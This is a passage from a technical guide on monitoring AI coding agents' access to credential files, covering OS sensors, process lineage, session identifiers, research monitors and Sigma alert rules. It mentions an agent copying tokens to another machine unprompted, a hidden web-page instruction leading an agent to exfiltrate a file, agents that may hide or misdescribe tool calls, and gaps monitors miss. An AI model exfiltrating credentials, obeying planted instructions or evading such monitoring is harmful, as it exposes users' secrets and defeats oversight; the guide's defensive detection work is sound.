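  (.event.open.file.path | test("/[.](aws|ssh)/"))
  and .event.open.fflag % 2 == 1)'
```

`jq` is a separate tool that filters structured text. The open event contains the file and a set of access flags, according to Apple's *es_event_open_t*, and the last line of the command checks the read flag. The file entry includes the path, the file's metadata and, according to Apple's *es_file_t*, whether macOS cut the path short. The event also identifies the process, including its executable and process ID, but doesn't include the command line. The sensor has to take that from the `exec` event that macOS sends when a program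 starts.

`eslogger` is useful for testing but a poor basis for a permanent log. It needs administrator rights and Full Disk Access, a macOS privacy permission. The manual page, *eslogger(1)*, warns that the output format may change without notice. `eslogger` also ignores events from its own process group, so it's best to make test reads from a separate terminal window.

The command above is also inefficient, because `eslogger` outputs every file open on the Mac and `jq` discards almost all of them. Software that connects directly to Endpoint Security can ask macOS for only the paths it needs. Apple calls this inverted muting. Muting normally suppresses events for listed paths, and inverting it suppresses everything else. Adapted to Dana's machine, Apple's example would look like this:

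```swift
es_invert_muting(client, ES_MUTE_INVERSION_TYPE_TARGET_PATH)
es_unmute_all_target_paths(client)
es_mute_path(client, "/Users/dana/.aws/", ES_MUTE_PATH_TYPE_TARGET_PREFIX)
es_mute_path(client, "/Users/dana/.ssh/", ES_MUTE_PATH_TYPE_TARGET_PREFIX)
```

This keeps the volume low, but a company needs Apple's permission to distribute software that uses the interface. Most companies would therefore buy an endpoint sensor rather than build one. Unlike `eslogger`, such a sensor can also subscribe to authorisation events, which Elastic notes are suitable for blocking an action as well as recording it.

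### Object-access auditing on Windows

Windows can record file reads as event 4663 in its Security log, but only after an administrator turns on file auditing and marks the files to audit. The administrator marks a file or folder in its system access control list (SACL), which specifies which accesses to log and for which accounts. Microsoft's *Audit File System* states that the default SACLs produce no events, so turning on auditing alone does not log reads of Dana's keys.

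These PowerShell commands, which need an administrator's window, take both steps for her AWS folder:

```powershell
auditpol /set /subcategory:"File System" /success:enable
$dir = "C:\Users\dana\.aws"
$acl = Get-Acl -Path $dir -Audit
$rule = New-Object System.Security.AccessControl.FileSystemAuditRule(
  "Everyone", "ReadData", "ContainerInherit,ObjectInherit", "None", "Success")
$acl.AddAuditRule($rule)
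Set-Acl -Path $dir -AclObject $acl
```

New files in the folder inherit the setting. The administrator has to repeat every command after the first for `.ssh` and for each user, with the new path in `$dir`. A company with many machines would normally turn on auditing through Group Policy, the central settings system for Windows.

Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object* lists the event's fields, including the account, logon ID, file path, full program path, process ID and type of access (`0x1` for reading data). The event shows that a program used its right to read, which is slightly stronger evidence than a record that the program opened the file. But it doesn't include the command line or the parent process. An analyst has to get those from the matching event 4688, which records the program's start and includes the command line only if an administrator has enabled it.

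The list of file access types to monitor at the end of Microsoft's page includes writing, deleting and changing permissions but not reading, so a team that copied it would miss the theft of a key. However, the page also recommends monitoring every access to critical files, which surely include private keys.

The number of logged events depends almost entirely on the SACLs. Microsoft warns that unnecessary SACLs will overload the log with useless information. Netwrix, which sells auditing software, gives an example in which work on an Office document produced 230 events, nearly half of them for short-lived temporary files. Credential folders contain few temporary files, so a SACL limited to those folders should produce far fewer events.

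### Differences between platforms

Because the four mechanisms record different details, a rule written for one often needs changes before it works on another:

| | Linux audit | Falco | macOS Endpoint Security | Windows event 4663 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a read | Open for reading | Open for reading | Open, with access flags | Use of the right to read |
| Setup for several users | Rules for each home directory | One rule | One filter in `eslogger`, or a list of paths in a sensor | A SACL on each user's folder |
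| Command line | Yes, but may be cut short | Yes | In the `exec` event | In event 4688, if enabled |
| Parent process | Process ID | Name, with earlier ancestors | Process ID | In event 4688 |
| Main cost | Checking system calls against rules | Processing opens across the machine | Every open in `eslogger`, but only chosen paths in a sensor | Large logs if SACLs cover too much |

An endpoint sensor doesn't necessarily remove these differences. Elastic's macOS-only rule *First Time Python Accessed Sensitive Credential Files* uses file-open events, which Elastic's sensor collects only for known sensitive paths. Elastic's Linux rule for root credentials uses the audit system instead. A company whose laptops run different operating systems should therefore test each one by reading a file that contains no real secret, and not assume that "file monitoring" in a product description includes reads.

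### Identifying the agent

A file-access event records which program opened the file, but that may not show that an agent was involved. Hernández and Lo Prete found that the three agents they examined look quite different at the operating-system level. Claude Code runs as a program bundled with Bun, a JavaScript runtime. Codex CLI is a standalone Rust program with its own executable path. Gemini CLI is a script that runs under the machine's shared copy of Node.

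A rule for `node` would therefore match a lot of unrelated software, while a rule that excludes `node` would miss Gemini CLI. Splunk's *Windows Cloud Sensitive File Read Access By Uncommon Process* has the second problem. It searches event 4663 for reads of Azure credential files, but to reduce false alarms it ignores programs that often have a legitimate reason to open them, including the standard installations of Node, Python and PowerShell. Windows would still record a read by Gemini CLI, but the rule would discard it, along with reads by any agent that ran its commands in PowerShell.

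Sysdig identifies each agent by its installation path and process lineage, the chain of parent and child processes that led to an event. Someone has to update these identifiers when vendors change how they package their agents. Codex CLI, for example, ran on Node before OpenAI rewrote it in Rust.

Once the agents are identified, Sysdig's rules check for reads of sensitive files, other programs accessing an agent's configuration folder, command-line flags that disable safety controls, and new installations. Carter (2026) explains in *Runtime security for AI coding agents* that the rules use standard Falco components, so a team could write similar ones. Sysdig supplies its own to paying customers. Hernández and Lo Prete report tuning Sysdig's rules on production systems but give no false-alarm rate, so it's hard to judge how well the rules work.

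Lineage matters because agents start so many programs. In Sysdig's ten-second session, the kernel recorded 64 program starts, while an agent-side log would probably have contained about five tool calls, because each loop iteration ran only one command in a short-lived shell. This was a single session, and Sysdig doesn't report the number of file opens, but it was probably much higher than 64 because most programs open several library files as they start. Recording every open would therefore use a lot of resources, which is a good reason to select credential paths as early as possible.

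### The deployment example in the system's log

The table shows how a macOS sensor could record both forms of the agent's read, as well as the read by AWS's command-line tool when the agent tests the repaired script. The sensor has added the command line and lineage from process events:

| | File-reading tool | Shell tool | Test of `./deploy.sh` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | `09:14:31Z` | `09:14:31Z` | `09:16:02Z` |
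| User | `dana` | `dana` | `dana` |
| File | `/Users/dana/.aws/credentials` | `/Users/dana/.aws/credentials` | `/Users/dana/.aws/credentials` |
| Access | Read | Read | Read |
| Program | `claude` | `cat` | `aws` |
| Command line | `claude` | `cat /Users/dana/.aws/credentials` | `aws s3 sync build s3://shop` |
| Parent | `zsh`, in Dana's terminal | `zsh`, started by the agent | `bash`, running `deploy.sh` |
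| Earlier ancestors | The terminal application | `claude` | `zsh`, then `claude` |

All three events contain the same full path, so the file is easier to search for here than in the agent's log. A rule that checks for `claude` anywhere in the lineage would match all three events, while one that checks only the program's name would match only the first.

The third match captures an access that the agent's log would omit, but the AWS tool was working normally and the keys never reached the model. The file event doesn't show whether a read exposed the keys to the model, so an analyst has to infer that from the program and its command line.

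### Missing context

None of the four mechanisms records what Dana asked for, so the system's log is the same whether she requested a deployment repair or a summary of open issues. Hernández and Lo Prete accept this limit and look for behaviour that shouldn't happen whatever the prompt was, rather than trying to infer the agent's intent. This works fairly well for detecting a program outside the agent's process family that opens the agent's token folder, but less well for AWS credentials, which a coding agent may need for an ordinary task. To see the request itself, an analyst has to link the event to the agent's own log.

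The system's log also omits attempts that never reach the kernel. If the agent asks to read the credentials file and Dana refuses, no program opens the file, so the operating system records nothing. A `PreToolUse` hook would capture that attempt, which may be an early sign of prompt injection.

A laptop's sensor can also miss agents that run in another environment on the same machine. On Windows, developers often run command-line tools in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, whose current version keeps its Linux files on a virtual disk. A SACL on `C:\Users\dana\.aws` does not cover a separate `.aws` folder on that disk. A container on a Mac normally runs inside a Linux virtual machine, so macOS may attribute the container's access to shared folders to the virtualisation software rather than the agent.

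Whether the laptop's sensor can record an MCP server's file access depends on where the server runs. If `check_deployment` runs on Dana's laptop, the operating system records the server opening `~/.aws/credentials`, which the agent's log would omit. If the server runs on a remote machine and uses keys stored there, the laptop's sensor can record only a network connection. The company can install a sensor on a remote server it operates, but for a server run by an outside provider, it must rely on whatever logs the provider makes available.

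## Linking a file read to the tool call that caused it

The operating system can record that `cat` opened `~/.aws/credentials` under Dana's account, but Dana could have typed that command herself. Elastic argues for hooks because an endpoint sensor can't distinguish an agent's activity from the developer's when it happens under her account in processes she launched. Any read that appears in the agent's log can be attributed to the agent, since only the agent could have made a tool call with the command `cat ~/.aws/credentials`.

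When an agent runs as a separate program, the operating system alone can usually distinguish it from its user, so Elastic overstates the problem for these agents. Sysdig points out that kernel-level recording covers the whole process tree, including each process's ancestry. If `cat` descends from `claude`, Claude Code started it, and if it descends only from Dana's terminal, she probably typed it. However, the operating system alone can't connect the read to a request.

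The agent's log has the opposite weakness, because it omits what a subprocess does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also describes this limit. If the log has no entry for a read, Dana or a script that the agent started may have opened the file. An analyst has to link the two records to learn both who read the file and why.

### A separate account for the agent

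The simplest method is to run the agent under its own operating-system account, such as `dana-agent`. File events already include the account, so the SIEM needs no join to identify the agent. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. When the agent works for one person, he also wants each request to include that person's identity, so that the logs show both.

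Linux audit can already record both the account that reads a file and the account that originally logged in. The login ID, listed as `auid` in Red Hat's *Appendix B. Audit System Reference*, stays the same when a user switches accounts. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)* warns administrators not to set it again in `sudo` or `su`, because that would overwrite the original user. If Dana logs in and starts the agent with `sudo -u dana-agent`, the agent's reads will have `dana-agent` as the user and `dana` as the login ID. Her own reads will have `dana` in both fields.

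On Windows, Codex creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and runs the agent's commands under one of them. If a command opens `.aws\credentials`, Windows event 4663 should name the sandbox account instead of the developer's. OpenAI added the accounts to control network access. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that the company wanted to block network access for the agent's commands but not the developer's, and Windows Firewall couldn't single out the agent's commands while they ran under the developer's account.

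The main program, `codex.exe`, still runs as the developer, so any file it opens itself appears under her name. OpenAI also documents a fallback mode, `unelevated`, which derives its restricted access from the current user's account, so the account name no longer identifies the agent. Neither mode is meant to keep the agent away from the keys. Wiesen writes that the sandbox should be able to read whatever the real user can, and the setup program grants the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile folder.

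Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a more restrictive design for Windows, in which each agent has its own account and its actions should be distinguishable from the user's. The feature was a preview, off by default, and Microsoft named only Copilot Actions as using it. Agents could request access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents and Downloads but not `.aws`.

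A separate account can also stop the agent from doing its job. The usual permissions on `~/.aws/credentials` allow only Dana to read it, so `dana-agent` couldn't open the file to test the deployment. Dana could give the agent access to her keys, but AWS's logs would then record its actions as hers. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes how an agent's actions can't be distinguished from a person's in any downstream log when the agent uses that person's credential. Giving the agent its own AWS key would fix the attribution in both the local logs and AWS's logs, but Dana would have another key to manage.

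### Process lineage

Tracking process lineage works when the agent runs under the developer's existing account. The sensor detects when a known agent program starts, marks that process as the root of a session, and passes the mark to all its descendants. When a marked process opens a credential file, the sensor attributes the read to the agent.

The sensor should pass the mark from parent to child when each process starts. If a parent exits before its child, Linux assigns the child to another process, often the system's service manager, so a sensor that looks up the parents later will lose the connection. Operating systems also reuse process IDs, so a reliable identifier needs the start time as well. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* includes such an identifier for self-hosted AI platforms, which combines the platform's name with the root process's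 ID and start time. It is unique only within one machine, so a company-wide search must also include the machine's ID.

In a July 2026 investigation by Elastic, analysts traced two leads to the same computer, a suspicious domain that a process under a coding agent had contacted and a group of endpoint alerts. Lineage helped them assemble the events into one sequence. Elastic found it harder to decide whether the activity was malicious, because the parent program was a trusted coding agent and the network services it used also had legitimate uses.

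Lineage is less reliable when a person and an agent share a program. In an editor such as Cursor, commands from the agent and commands that Dana types in the built-in terminal may both descend from the editor. Claude Code also lets a user run a shell command by typing an exclamation mark before it. In both cases, lineage shows which program started the command but not whether the command came from the model or the user.

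An agent can also cause a file read outside its own process tree by asking a background service that was already running to open the file. Even a complete process lineage links the read only to a session, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.

### A shared session identifier

To find the tool call, the file event and the agent's record need a common key. Sysdig collects both hook events and system-call events, and its `coding_agent.session_id` field appears on both. Its documentation calls this field "the join key between the two lanes". The useful fields are:

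| Field | What it contains | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `coding_agent.session_id` | The agent's own session identifier | Both |
| `coding_agent.session_root_pid` | The process ID at the root of the agent's session | Both |
| `coding_agent.tool.name` | The tool the agent called | Hook event |
| `coding_agent.tool.input_command` | The command, if there is one | Hook event |
| `coding_agent.tool.real_file_path` | The resolved path the tool targeted | Hook event |
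| `coding_agent.tool.invocation_id` | The identifier of the individual tool call | Hook event |

A hook event contains the session identifier because the agent supplies it. The kernel has no such identifier, so Sysdig recovers it from the agent's command line, a record the agent keeps for each process, or the name of the session's transcript file. An agent with Dana's permissions could probably alter those files. The root process ID comes from the process tree instead, so it is a useful check on the recovered identifier.

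A team without Sysdig can build the same link. The hook script can find the agent's process among its own ancestor processes and add that process's ID and start time to each record. The sensor adds the same two values to file events, and the SIEM uses them to look up the session.

### Joining the records in the deployment example

Suppose Dana's agent ran `cat ~/.aws/credentials` and later tested the repaired script with `./deploy.sh`. The SIEM holds the agent's tool calls in one table and the operating system's file events in another. The calls have a start time from `PreToolUse` and an end time from `PostToolUse`, and the sensor has added the session to the file events:

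```sql
SELECT f.time, f.program, c.call_id, c.arguments
FROM file_events AS f
LEFT JOIN agent_calls AS c
  ON  c.host = f.host
  AND c.session = f.session
  AND f.time BETWEEN c.started AND c.ended
WHERE f.file LIKE '%/.aws/credentials'
  AND f.session IS NOT NULL
ORDER BY f.time;
```

The query would return two rows:

| Time | Program | Call identifier | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| `09:14:31Z` | `cat` | `toolu_01B` | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` |
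| `09:16:02Z` | `aws` | `toolu_01C` | `./deploy.sh` |

The join links the AWS tool's read to a particular tool call, which is impossible with either log alone. If Dana ran an AWS command in another terminal at the same time, that read would have no agent session, so the query would exclude it.

The query doesn't join on the path, because the path doesn't appear in the arguments of `./deploy.sh`. It uses `LEFT JOIN` to keep reads by the agent's process tree that match no tool call. Those reads are worth investigating because they may come from a missing hook or a program the agent left running.

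Ordinary timing gaps can also make it hard to link a read to its tool call. A command that runs in the background may open the file after its tool call has ended. A call that fails or is interrupted by a crash may have no recorded end time, so it needs a default one. If the agent runs several calls at once, one read can match more than one of them, and the analyst has to choose between them based on the program and arguments.

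Claude Code offers a more precise link for shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, when tracing is on, programs started through the Bash and PowerShell tools inherit the environment variable `TRACEPARENT`, which identifies the individual tool execution. Their child processes normally inherit it too. A sensor that recorded this variable for each new process could match `aws` to the `./deploy.sh` call without relying on timing. It should record only that variable, because other environment variables often contain passwords.

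This wouldn't cover Claude Code's file-reading tool, which opens the file in the agent's own process. Tracing is also in beta and off by default. Even with tracing on, Claude Code doesn't set the variable by default when the company routes model traffic through its own proxy, and a program can remove or change the variable before starting another program.

### Matching the model's messages to system calls

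The methods so far need the agent's cooperation to show what the user asked for. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove that need on Linux by capturing the model's messages from outside the agent. The messages are encrypted in transit, but the agent has to pass them to an encryption library as plain text. AgentSight uses eBPF to attach probes to that library's read and write functions and to system calls, so it records both the model's response and the resulting file access without agent hooks.

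A separate program then uses three signals to link a response to later actions. It checks whether the process that took the action descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and whether the action's arguments match text in the response, such as a filename. For `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, all three signals could match. A second language model then reads the linked events and looks for signs of an attack.

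A tool call can cause a read that happens after the time window closes. If Dana takes five seconds to approve the command, the read falls outside the window. When `./deploy.sh` starts `aws`, the read may also fall outside it, and the model's response doesn't contain the name of the credentials file, so only lineage can link the read to the call. Zheng and colleagues claim that the signals together definitively establish causation, but they don't report how often the links are wrong.

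AgentSight was tested on a case close to credential theft. A hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to read `/etc/passwd`, a Linux file that lists user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the sequence from the web page to the upload and condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model identified it as an attack. This was a single successful demonstration, so it can't provide an error rate.

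Capturing the messages can show whether the keys reached the model, which file events alone cannot. If they did, they will appear in the agent's next request and in AgentSight's capture, which then needs the same protection as the credential file.

### Labels that follow files

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a kernel-level monitor to assign labels in advance instead of matching after the event. It also captures the model's messages with eBPF. When it detects a new prompt, it gives the agent's thread a numbered label, which child processes inherit. If a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe attaches the label to the file, and a process that later opens the file receives the label. Labels pass through network sockets in a similar way.

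When the agent reads `~/.aws/credentials`, labeling gives much the same result as lineage, except that the label identifies one prompt rather than a whole session. The difference between the two methods matters more for delayed effects, where something the agent wrote influences another program after the agent has exited. Lineage fails in these cases because the later program isn't in the agent's process tree, and a half-second window fails because hours may have passed.

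Bao and colleagues present two case studies of delayed effects. In one, the effect appeared outside the agent's process tree after the agent had exited, and in the other it appeared in a separate agent session. AgentLoupe linked each effect to the earlier interaction that caused it. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

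They did compare the two systems' effect on speed. They ran Claude Code on one four-core Linux machine and averaged five runs of each task:

| Task | No monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 167.14 s | 174.70 s (+4.5%) | 174.65 s (+4.5%) |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 102.90 s (+2.5%) | 108.40 s (+8.0%) |
| Compiling source code | 23.00 s | 23.40 s (+1.7%) | 24.78 s (+7.7%) |

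Most developers would probably tolerate these delays. Passing on labels caused nearly all of AgentLoupe's delay in the compilation task. With that function off, the task took 22.97 seconds, slightly less than with no monitoring at all, which suggests that differences of a percent or so may be chance. In their own test of AgentSight, with three runs per task, Zheng and colleagues measured overheads of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% for the same kinds of task.

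The accuracy of the labels is a bigger uncertainty, because Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe wrongly adds or misses one. Suppose the agent repairs `deploy.sh` on Monday and Dana runs it herself on Tuesday. The shell receives a label from the script and passes that label to `aws`, which opens the credentials file. AgentLoupe would link this read to Monday's prompt. The agent's edit did influence the read, but an alert that named the agent as the reader would be wrong.

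If Dana only opened the script in her editor, the editor and any program she later started from it could also receive the label. AgentLoupe limits this spread somewhat by starting a new label with each prompt, preventing older labels from replacing newer ones, and letting users exclude noisy paths or set labels to expire. Nobody has yet shown how well these limits work on a developer's machine over several weeks.

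*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach without reading the model's messages. Its system marks processes and files connected to an agent, but it can't link them to a prompt. When a child process exits, the system passes the mark to its parent, so that the link survives short-lived programs. If Dana ran `cat deploy.sh` in her own terminal, the mark would apparently pass from the script to `cat`, then to her shell, and then to every command she ran afterwards.

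Agent-Warden reproduced the expected links in all 30 runs on each of two types of computer, with both of its methods for storing the marks. Every run used the same predefined sequence, so the results demonstrate repeatability but provide little evidence about false links. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule can produce false links. They also note that the system can't observe file access through io_uring or memory mapping, and that marks on files disappear after a restart and sometimes when memory runs low.

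### Choosing a link

The right method depends on what the analyst needs to know:

| Question | Link that is usually enough |
|---|---|
| Did the agent's programs open the file, or did Dana's? | A separate account or process lineage |
| Which agent session was it? | A shared session identifier |
| Which tool call led to the read? | The session identifier and the call's start and end times, or `TRACEPARENT` for shell commands |
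| Did the keys reach the model? | The captured messages |
| Did an agent's earlier work influence a later read by another program? | Labels on files |

For alerts on credential files, lineage and a session identifier should be enough in most cases. They work with ordinary endpoint sensors and hooks, and they let an analyst find the program that opened the file and the request behind it. AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden all rely on Linux's eBPF, so they wouldn't work on a developer's Mac. Labels are most useful in an investigation, where an analyst can discard a false link. Using them for automatic alerts is risky until someone measures their errors.

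The dispute over where to record has lasted partly because nobody has published a comparison of the methods on the same activity. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes part of the necessary measurement. Its fidelity score compares the tool calls an agent reports with those an independent system intercepts, and counts calls the agent invented, hid or misdescribed. The score would test the agent's log but not the link from a call to a file read.

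A fuller test would use machines where the researchers know the cause of every credential read. Some reads would come directly from the agent, and others from programs it started, a person working in another terminal, or files an agent had changed days before. The researchers would run every linking method at once and count the reads each one missed or attributed to the wrong cause. If lineage correctly separated the agent's reads from the person's in nearly every case, attribution would no longer be a good argument for hooks.

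Analysts might still need hooks to judge whether a read was harmless. To test that, the researchers could give two groups of analysts the same alerts, but include the user's request and the tool call for only one group. They could then compare how many alerts each group judged correctly and how long it took.

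## Alerting on every read of a listed path

Once a team can tell an agent's file reads from a person's, it has to decide which of the agent's reads an analyst should look at. The simplest policy is to list the files that hold valuable secrets and alert whenever an agent opens one, regardless of what the user asked for or how the agent usually behaves.

### The case for a fixed list

Very few tasks require an agent to see a private key. An agent may need to log in to a server or deploy to AWS, but `ssh` and AWS's command-line tool read the keys themselves. In the deployment example, the agent may have opened `~/.aws/credentials` to check that the account named in the script exists. Even for that innocent purpose, it didn't need to read the file. It could have run `aws configure list-profiles`, which prints the names of the stored profiles without their keys, or `aws sts get-caller-identity`,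 which reports whose keys the tool is using.

One read is enough to expose a key to the model and its provider, and the agent may keep a copy in its session history on disk. The key is exposed whether the agent was repairing a script or following planted instructions, so the analyst doesn't need to establish intent to know that exposure occurred. A rule that alerts only on unusual reads could stop flagging an exposure that happens every day.

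In OpenAI's incident with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent opened credential caches and copied tokens to another machine, with no attacker involved. A rule that listed those caches could have matched when the agent first opened one, before it copied the tokens.

Fixed rules are also easy to test and explain. To test a rule, its author can have an agent read a dummy file at a listed path and check that an alert fires. If a developer asks why security called, the team can explain in one sentence which rule the read triggered, and that explanation stays consistent over time.

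The weakest part of the case for these alerts is the claim that few tasks need the listed files, which nobody seems to have measured. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), a ready-made rule for the company's SIEM, describes an AI tool's access to credential stores as unusual and worth investigating. But it cites no figures and says that development work may occasionally involve such files. Elastic labels the rule's noise level "medium". A fixed list also can't cover secrets in places its author didn't anticipate, such as a password pasted into meeting notes.

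### Disclosure and use

A program can open a credential file without revealing its contents. When `ssh` connects to a server, it uses the private key to sign a message and sends the signature rather than the key. AWS's command-line tool signs its requests in a similar way. The agent receives only what these programs print, which normally doesn't include the secret.

| Action by the agent | Program that opens the file | Where the secret goes |
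|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool on `~/.aws/credentials` | The agent | The model's context |
| `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | `cat` | The model's context |
| `aws s3 sync build s3://shop` | `aws` | It stays inside `aws` |
| `git fetch` over SSH | `ssh` | It stays inside `ssh` |
| `aws configure get aws_secret_access_key` | `aws` | The model's context |
| `scp ~/.aws/credentials backup:` | `scp` | Another machine |

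A rule for disclosure should therefore ignore a program that reads its own credential file but match any other program that opens it. MITRE's *Detect Suspicious Access to Private Key Files and Export Attempts Across Platforms* similarly excludes a list of harmless programs, including `ssh.exe`. Each program should be excluded only when it reads its own credential file, because `ssh` has no ordinary reason to open AWS keys.

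Some commands print the secret, but their file events look the same as those from normal use of the tool, so they need a rule of their own. These include `aws configure export-credentials`, `gh auth token` and the `aws configure get` command in the table.

Alerts are harder to filter for a general-purpose program such as Python. A deployment script that uses AWS's Python library and a script that prints the keys both open the credentials file, and both reads appear under `python3`. Elastic notes that Python-based tools such as `aws-cli` and `gcloud` have good reason to open credential files, and suggests excluding trusted programs by their path. This works when the path belongs to a single tool, but some copies of AWS's tool run under a shared Python installation, and excluding that would also exclude every Python script the agent writes. It is safer to exclude only commands that run the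 tool's own script, and to accept alerts from other Python programs.

Excluding the files themselves is riskier. One rule on detection.fyi, a site that republishes detection rules, matches when a script interpreter or installed package opens a developer secret and then contacts a cloud metadata service within a minute. The rule leaves out cloud credential files because legitimate cloud libraries read them before trying that service. This avoids many false alarms, but the rule wouldn't match malware that took only the AWS keys.

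A hook that runs after each tool call can test for disclosure more directly by searching the tool's output for text that looks like a key, such as the header of a private key file or the letters `AKIA`, which begin a long-term AWS key ID. The hook should record only whether it found a match, so that it doesn't copy the secret into the log. This check also covers unlisted files. However, it would miss output that the agent had encoded first, and it would need another pattern for the secret half of an AWS key, which has no fixed prefix.

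An agent can do a great deal of damage with keys it never sees. If it runs `aws` with Dana's keys, for example, it can delete her company's storage. One rule on detection.fyi covers destructive AWS commands started by a coding agent, and its description cites a malicious release of Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code. Detecting that kind of harm requires a rule about commands, since the file read is the same for a safe deployment and a destructive one.

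### Three tiers of files

Two questions determine how a rule should treat a file: what a stranger could do with its contents, and how often an honest task requires an agent to see them. The answers produce three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What to do when an agent reads one |
|---|---|---|
| Private keys and cloud credentials | Private keys in `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws/credentials`, AWS's token caches, `~/.kube/config`, `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`, `~/.npmrc` | Raise a high-severity alert for every disclosure |
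| Project `.env` files | `.env`, `.env.local` | Raise a medium-severity alert, or a high one if the file is outside the current project or holds production secrets |
| Low-value files | `~/.ssh/known_hosts`, public keys, `~/.ssh/config`, `~/.aws/config` | Keep the event but raise no alert |

A private key or cloud credential can give access to a whole company's systems, and an agent rarely needs to read one. Token caches are also on the list because a temporary token can give the same access until it expires.

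Project `.env` files are harder to classify. An agent that adds a database setting has an obvious reason to open the file, such as checking the existing variable names. The secrets inside may be worthless test passwords or the keys to a live payment system. An agent repairing one project seldom needs another project's `.env`, so a rule can compare the file's path with the working directory. Hook records include that directory, so the rule doesn't need a baseline. Templates such as `.env.example` should contain no secrets and can be left off the list.

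`known_hosts` contains the names and public keys of servers Dana has connected to. It could show an attacker where a stolen key might work, but it doesn't let anyone log in. It is most useful to an analyst who is already investigating a read of the private key next to it.

### Building the rule

Whoever writes the alert rule first has to choose which event triggers it. In the agent's log, the best choice is the record made before the tool call, because it includes attempts that the developer refuses. In the operating system's log, the best choice is the file-open event.

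Before writing any conditions, whoever writes the rule should check that the sensor reports opens of every file on the list. Elastic's sensor reports opens only for paths classed as sensitive. The Windows list Elastic published for version 7.15 covered the `.ssh` folder and files ending in `.pem` or `.key`, but not `.env`, `.npmrc` or `.kube\config`. Its pattern for AWS was `?:\Users\*\.aws\credentials\*`. Read literally, this matches files inside a folder called `credentials`, but AWS's tools use a file with that name.

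To limit the volume, that version of the sensor also sent only one event per process for each pattern. With tiers, this can create a gap, although Elastic argued that reporting the first access was enough to prevent one. A single pattern covered the whole `.ssh` folder, so if an agent's process opened `known_hosts` in the morning and a private key in the afternoon, the sensor would have reported only the harmless read. This matters less for short-lived malware than for an agent, whose process can run all day. Later versions may behave differently, so this needs a test.

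On Macs, a team can monitor the paths it chooses with osquery, an open-source tool that presents operating-system data as database tables. According to Material Security's *File Access Monitoring with Osquery*, osquery 5.10.2 and later can report any process that opens a listed file on macOS Ventura or newer. A team could use this to cover `.env` files if the endpoint sensor doesn't.

The next step is to identify the agent and the programs it starts. If the sensor already adds a session identifier to every process that descends from an agent, the rule only has to check for that field. Otherwise the SIEM has to work out which processes descend from an agent. *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant* (Elastic, 2026) shows one method. Its query searches recent process events for programs whose parent is a known agent and collects the parents' identifiers. It then looks for those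 identifiers in the list of ancestors that Elastic's sensor attaches to each alert, so it can recognise a program several steps below the agent.

That rule identifies OpenClaw, which runs under Node, by checking the command line as well as the program's name. The same approach should work for Gemini CLI, which also runs under Node. The rule searches existing alerts and fires only if it finds at least two different kinds, so a single read wouldn't trigger it. A rule author could apply the same checks to file-open events.

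The author can then write the conditions. Sigma is an open format for detection rules, and converters translate it into the query languages of different SIEMs. This version covers the agent's log, with field names based on the common record format described earlier:

```yaml
title: Agent tool call exposes a private key or cloud credential
status: experimental
logsource:
  product: coding_agent
  service: tool_calls
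detection:
  secret_file:
    tool: Read
    resolved_path|contains:
      - '/.ssh/'
      - '/.aws/credentials'
      - '/.aws/sso/cache/'
      - '/.aws/cli/cache/'
  public_file:
    resolved_path|endswith:
      - '.pub'
      - '/.ssh/known_hosts'
      - '/.ssh/config'
      - '/.ssh/authorized_keys'
  printing_command:
    tool: Bash
    arguments|contains:
      - 'aws configure get aws_secret_access_key'
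      - 'aws configure export-credentials'
      - 'gh auth token'
  condition: (secret_file and not public_file) or printing_command
level: high
tags:
  - attack.credential-access
  - attack.t1552.001
```

The rule covers the whole `.ssh` folder except the public files, because a private key can have any name. A list limited to `id_rsa` and `id_ed25519` would miss a key called `work-laptop`. The rule also checks the resolved path so that a symbolic link can't hide the target.

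Shell commands have no path field, so they need a separate rule that searches the command itself:

```yaml
detection:
  shell:
    tool: Bash
  key_path:
    arguments|re: '\.aws/credentials|\.ssh/id_\w*([^\w.]|$)'
  condition: shell and key_path
level: medium
```

The second half of the pattern matches `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` and `~/.ssh/id_*` but not `~/.ssh/id_ed25519.pub`. Some SIEMs support only simpler patterns, so the rule's author may have to rewrite the pattern. The severity is lower because the command may only use the key, as in `ssh -i ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 server`. The rule misses `cd ~/.aws && cat credentials` because the command doesn't contain the full path.

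File events cover that case. This rule assumes that the sensor has added the agent's session identifier:

```yaml
title: Agent's process tree opens a private key or cloud credential
status: experimental
logsource:
  product: macos
  category: file_access
detection:
  from_agent:
    agent_session|exists: true
  secret_file:
    file_path|contains:
      - '/.ssh/'
      - '/.aws/credentials'
      - '/.aws/sso/cache/'
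      - '/.aws/cli/cache/'
  public_file:
    file_path|endswith:
      - '.pub'
      - '/.ssh/known_hosts'
      - '/.ssh/config'
      - '/.ssh/authorized_keys'
  ssh_use:
    program_path: '/usr/bin/ssh'
    file_path|contains: '/.ssh/'
  aws_use:
    program_path: '/usr/local/aws-cli/aws'
    file_path|contains: '/.aws/'
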